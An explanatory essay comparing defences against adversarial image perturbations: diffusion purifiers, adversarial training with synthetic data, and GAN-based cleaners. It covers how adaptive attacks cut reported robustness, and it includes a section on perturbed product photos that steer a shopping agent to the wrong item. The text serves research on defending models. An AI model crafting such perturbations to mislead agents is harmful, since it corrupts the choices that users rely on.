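The two main alternatives to a GAN-based defence are adversarial training and diffusion purification. Adversarial training makes the classifier itself robust, and its strongest versions now use hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Diffusion purification cleans the input, as Defense-GAN does, but its generator trains without a discriminator. The choice depends on how easy each defence is to train, how accurate it is on clean images and under adaptive attack, how much computation it needs per input, and what needs retraining when the classifier changes.

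### How a diffusion purifier works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Each training example mixes a clean image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε at a randomly chosen time step t:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 towards 0 as t increases, so later steps contain less image and more noise. The network ε_θ receives x_t and t and predicts the noise. Training lowers the squared error:

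$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\big[\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2\big]$$

Training the network is ordinary regression, because the right answer for every example is known. To purify an image, the defender adds noise up to a chosen step t*, uses the network to remove it gradually, and passes the result to the classifier.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used a schedule of 1,000 noising steps. After 100 steps, the image keeps about 95% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 is about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times as large.

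However, small changes add up across pixels. If the attacker changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full budget, the perturbation's ℓ2 size is still about ten times the noise's standard deviation along the perturbation's direction, so the noise hides the perturbation without erasing it. The denoising network has to remove the rest, and an attacker who knows the network can look for a perturbation that it preserves.

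### Which GAN problems this removes

A diffusion model trains one network on one loss, so training can't circle a solution or fail because one network gets too far ahead of another. The loss averages the error over all the training images, so unlike a GAN's, it rises if the model leaves out a kind of image. Purification doesn't need a search for the GAN's latent vector z with many restarts, and defenders can often skip training by downloading a public diffusion model.

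Choosing the settings is still difficult. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much can turn the image into one of another class. *NADD* uses more noise than earlier purifiers and compensates by pulling the image towards a random point near the input:

$$\bar{x}=x+r\,\frac{v}{\|v\|},\qquad r\in[\kappa_{\min},\kappa_{\max}]$$

Here v is a random direction, and the minimum distance is meant to keep the purifier from copying the perturbation back. The pull still has to stop before the last steps, because robust accuracy was close to zero when it continued to the end. Searching too long hurts Defense-GAN for the same reason. The best stopping point also differed between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, so the settings depend partly on the attack the defender expects.

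MANI-Pure (Huang et al.) argues that limited image quality and vulnerability to adaptive attacks held back GAN purifiers, and it credits the success of diffusion models to stable training and better reconstructions. Image quality and training stability are convincing reasons to choose diffusion over GANs. Vulnerability to adaptive attacks is a weaker one, because diffusion purifiers have proved vulnerable too.

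### How DiffPure's claimed robustness fell

DiffPure introduced this type of purifier in 2022. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives its originally reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack as 70.64%. Differentiating through the whole purifier takes a lot of memory, so the original evaluation used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. Errors in that solution make the attack weaker.

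Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shortened purifier, which removes the same total noise in fewer, longer steps. They ran PGD for 200 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. DiffPure's accuracy was 46.8% under attack with these gradients, compared with 74.4% with gradients from the adjoint method.

They also compared BPDA with attacks that differentiate directly through the purifier or a shortened version of it. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at the same budget. DISCO is not a diffusion model.

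| Purifier | BPDA | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

DISCO is a fast purifier that is easy to train. Chen and Lu describe it as using a single loss, the ℓ1 distance between the purified image and the clean original. That avoids the instability of a GAN, but DISCO failed completely once the attacker differentiated through it, much as APE-GAN had.

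AutoAttack was also a poor test of these random purifiers. With the improved gradients, DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.8% under PGD. A high AutoAttack score is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a diffusion purifier than for an ordinary classifier.

Later attacks reduced the figure further. For DiffPure with a larger classifier, *ADBM* lists the originally reported 71.29%, 51.13% under Lee and Kim's method, and 45.83% under its own attack, which uses the full gradient. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, addressed vanishing and exploding gradients differently, by adding a loss at intermediate steps that disrupts the purifier's reconstruction. The attack worked better when they applied this loss throughout the process than only at the beginning or end.

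Defense-GAN's accuracy also fell as attacks improved, to 55% under BPDA and then to 3–5% under a better attack. Both defences looked robust in early tests because their gradients were hard to compute. But DiffPure's accuracy has levelled off at around 46% in these tests, whereas an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier scores zero under AutoAttack. The datasets and budgets are different, so these results don't measure how much better DiffPure is than Defense-GAN, but they suggest that some of DiffPure's protection is real.

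Weak tests of diffusion purifiers are still common. When Huang and colleagues attacked DiffPure with ten-step PGD, it kept 85.6% accuracy, one point below its clean accuracy. They used a CLIP classifier, so the result isn't directly comparable with Lee and Kim's, but an attack that lowers DiffPure's accuracy by only one point is probably too weak. The same caution applies to the 92.2% they report for MANI-Pure under AutoAttack, which they present as beating the best RobustBench result.

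### Current accuracy on CIFAR-10

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack and lowers their scores when stronger attacks reduce their accuracy further. Its best CIFAR-10 classifier in April 2026 had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. Its designers trained it with 300 million synthetic images.

Synthetic images help because adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training. A generative model supplies new images, and the classifier trains on attacked versions of them. On RobustBench, a 70-layer Wide ResNet from 2020 trained without extra images has 57.1% robust accuracy, while one from 2023 trained with 50 million synthetic images has 70.7%. The training methods also changed in those three years, so the images may not explain the whole gain. Still, a generative model may now be most useful before deployment, as a source of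 training data.

The next table compares CIFAR-10 defences at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The attacks differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | Clean | Under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' PGD training | 87.1% | 44.0% | AutoAttack |
| Adversarial training, 20 million synthetic images | 92.2% | 67.7% | AutoAttack |
| Best on RobustBench | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack |
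| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs |
| NADD | 90.2% | 59.5% | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs |
| Wang and Yu's attacker network | 90.9% | 1.5% | NATTACK queries |
| CAP-GAN | 85.6% | 43.6% | Square Attack queries |
| GanDef | 84.1% | 45.6% | PGD, 20 steps |

The fairest comparison is between NADD and the classifier adversarially trained with 20 million synthetic images, because both use a 28-layer Wide ResNet. On the lowest published score for each, the adversarially trained classifier leads by about eight points, and it also has higher clean accuracy. NADD's 71.1% under AutoAttack would put it ahead, but its accuracy is only 59.5% under PGD, even though AutoAttack is usually the stronger attack on adversarially trained networks.

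CAP-GAN and GanDef look competitive with the older methods only because their tests were weaker. RobustBench also includes a 2019 defence that trained its classifier against a learned attack generator. It has 78.9% clean accuracy and 35.0% robust accuracy, though its small 20-layer classifier probably accounts for some of the gap.

High clean accuracy used to be the main attraction of attacker networks, but adversarial training has largely caught up. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, the adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on average, but the ten most robust models averaged 93.7%, about two points below a typical undefended Wide ResNet.

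### Current accuracy on ImageNet

Adversarial training has a larger lead on ImageNet, where the standard ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an adversarially trained Swin-L, a large transformer, with 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

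*NADD* reports 76.2% clean accuracy and 44.2% under AutoAttack, and calls this a record for both purification and adversarial training. The claim about adversarial training is wrong because the paper compares NADD only with older models that score at most 39.1%. Swin-L is a much larger classifier than the ones in NADD's tests, so a closer match is the adversarially trained ResNet-101 in Reznik and colleagues' list, with 71.0% clean accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy. Compared with that model, NADD looks better on clean images and about equal under attack, but AutoAttack overstated NADD's robustness on CIFAR-10 by more than 11 points.

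These scores cover only small perturbations of existing images. Reznik and colleagues looked for other weaknesses by searching for inputs to BigGAN, a GAN that generates images, that produced images two robust classifiers confidently labelled differently. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time, largely because exactly one classifier in each pair can match a person's choice. More informatively, 17 other robust classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

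### Time per input and retraining

Adversarial training adds no time when the classifier is in use. Diffusion purifiers can add seconds per image. *NADD* gives these times for one ImageNet image on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor:

| Purifier | Denoising steps | Runs per image | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 1 | 4.13 s |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 200 | 1 | 15.88 s |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 620 | 8 | 46.98 s |
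| NADD | 29 | 1 | 1.08 s |

The paper's claimed 47-fold speed-up is for the eight-run version, and the times in the table give a factor of about 43. NADD is about four times as fast as DiffPure. Cleaning a million images would still take 300 hours on one processor. A single-pass GAN cleaner should be much faster because it runs its generator only once. Defense-GAN has less of an advantage because it must run a search for every image.

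Adversarial training requires its extra computation earlier, while the classifier is being trained. Swin-L trained for 300 epochs with three PGD steps per batch. Each PGD step needs about as much computation as an ordinary update, so counting the update itself, the run was equivalent to roughly 1,200 ordinary epochs. A new architecture means repeating this training, whereas a purifier needs only new adaptive tests.

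### Purifiers for agents that read screens

Purifiers have more recently been used to protect AI agents that act on screenshots. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that picks a requested product from five on a shopping page. The attacker altered the photo of one product that wasn't requested by up to 64/255 per pixel, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable.

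A grey-box attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence. An adaptive attacker also knew the defence and optimised the perturbation through it for 60 steps. The main purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, is a diffusion model that adds more noise to the parts of the page the agent's model attends to. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 pages.

| Defence | Points lost on clean pages | Grey-box | Adaptive |
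|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same, with more background noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Diffusion with one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |

When the attacker knew the defence, Divide-and-Conquer lost 30 points and the fixed-noise purifier lost 34. With more background noise, the loss was only about eight points. That is promising, but the attack averaged over just two noise samples per step, compared with Lee and Kim's 20. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the diffusion purifiers' results under adaptive attack as upper limits.

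Shrinking photographs to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels lowered the agent's accuracy on questions about text in them by 35.7 points. Processing them as full-resolution tiles reduced the loss to 4.0 points, but that result combined 20 runs per image at 1.41 seconds each, or about 28 seconds in sequence. The study didn't test GANs, but a GAN purifier that rebuilds the whole image at a fixed size would probably lose small text too.

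### Bringing the discriminator back

Discriminators are now also used in image generation to make diffusion faster. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes adversarial distillation, in which a faster "student" model learns to replace a slow one. A discriminator compares the student's images with real images or the slow model's output. SDXL-Lightning uses this method to generate images in one step, and adds noise to both models' outputs before passing them to the discriminator.

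The closest example to a purifier is AddSR, which restores detail to low-quality photographs and uses a discriminator to reduce the number of steps. Its speed for this task is not evidence of robustness. Fast purifiers have used other methods. *DBLP*, for example, uses consistency distillation, which teaches a model to jump from different points on a denoising path to the same clean image. It adapts this training to start from attacked images, and reports faster purification with better image quality.

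A discriminator might still help a one-step purifier, since Räber and colleagues found that realistic output made their compression-based purifiers harder to attack, but it would bring back a second network and some of the instability of GAN training. A shorter purifier is easier to differentiate through, so its measured robustness might be lower, but the measurement would be more trustworthy.

### When a GAN-based defence is still reasonable

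A GAN purifier can still make sense if the images are narrow and uniform, such as scanned digits, so that a small generator reproduces clean inputs accurately, and if the defender can't retrain the classifier and has too little time per image for diffusion. Even then, it is only an extra layer against attackers who don't know about the purifier and can't send many queries. The defender should first check how accurately the existing classifier recognises reconstructions of clean images, because that accuracy is too low with Defense-GAN on CIFAR-10.

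Attacker networks are easier to justify for text. PGD makes small numerical changes, which have no direct equivalent in words, so a generator that rewrites sentences can produce attacks that PGD can't. DuoGuard is one example, although its results don't yet cover deliberate attacks.

A GAN-based defence is a poor choice for image classifiers that may face adaptive attackers. Adversarial training with synthetic images is the better default if the defender can retrain the classifier and knows roughly which perturbations to expect. If the defender can't retrain it but can accept a delay of a second or more per image, a diffusion purifier is better, provided it stays accurate enough under PGD with hundreds of steps, direct gradients and averaging over many random runs.
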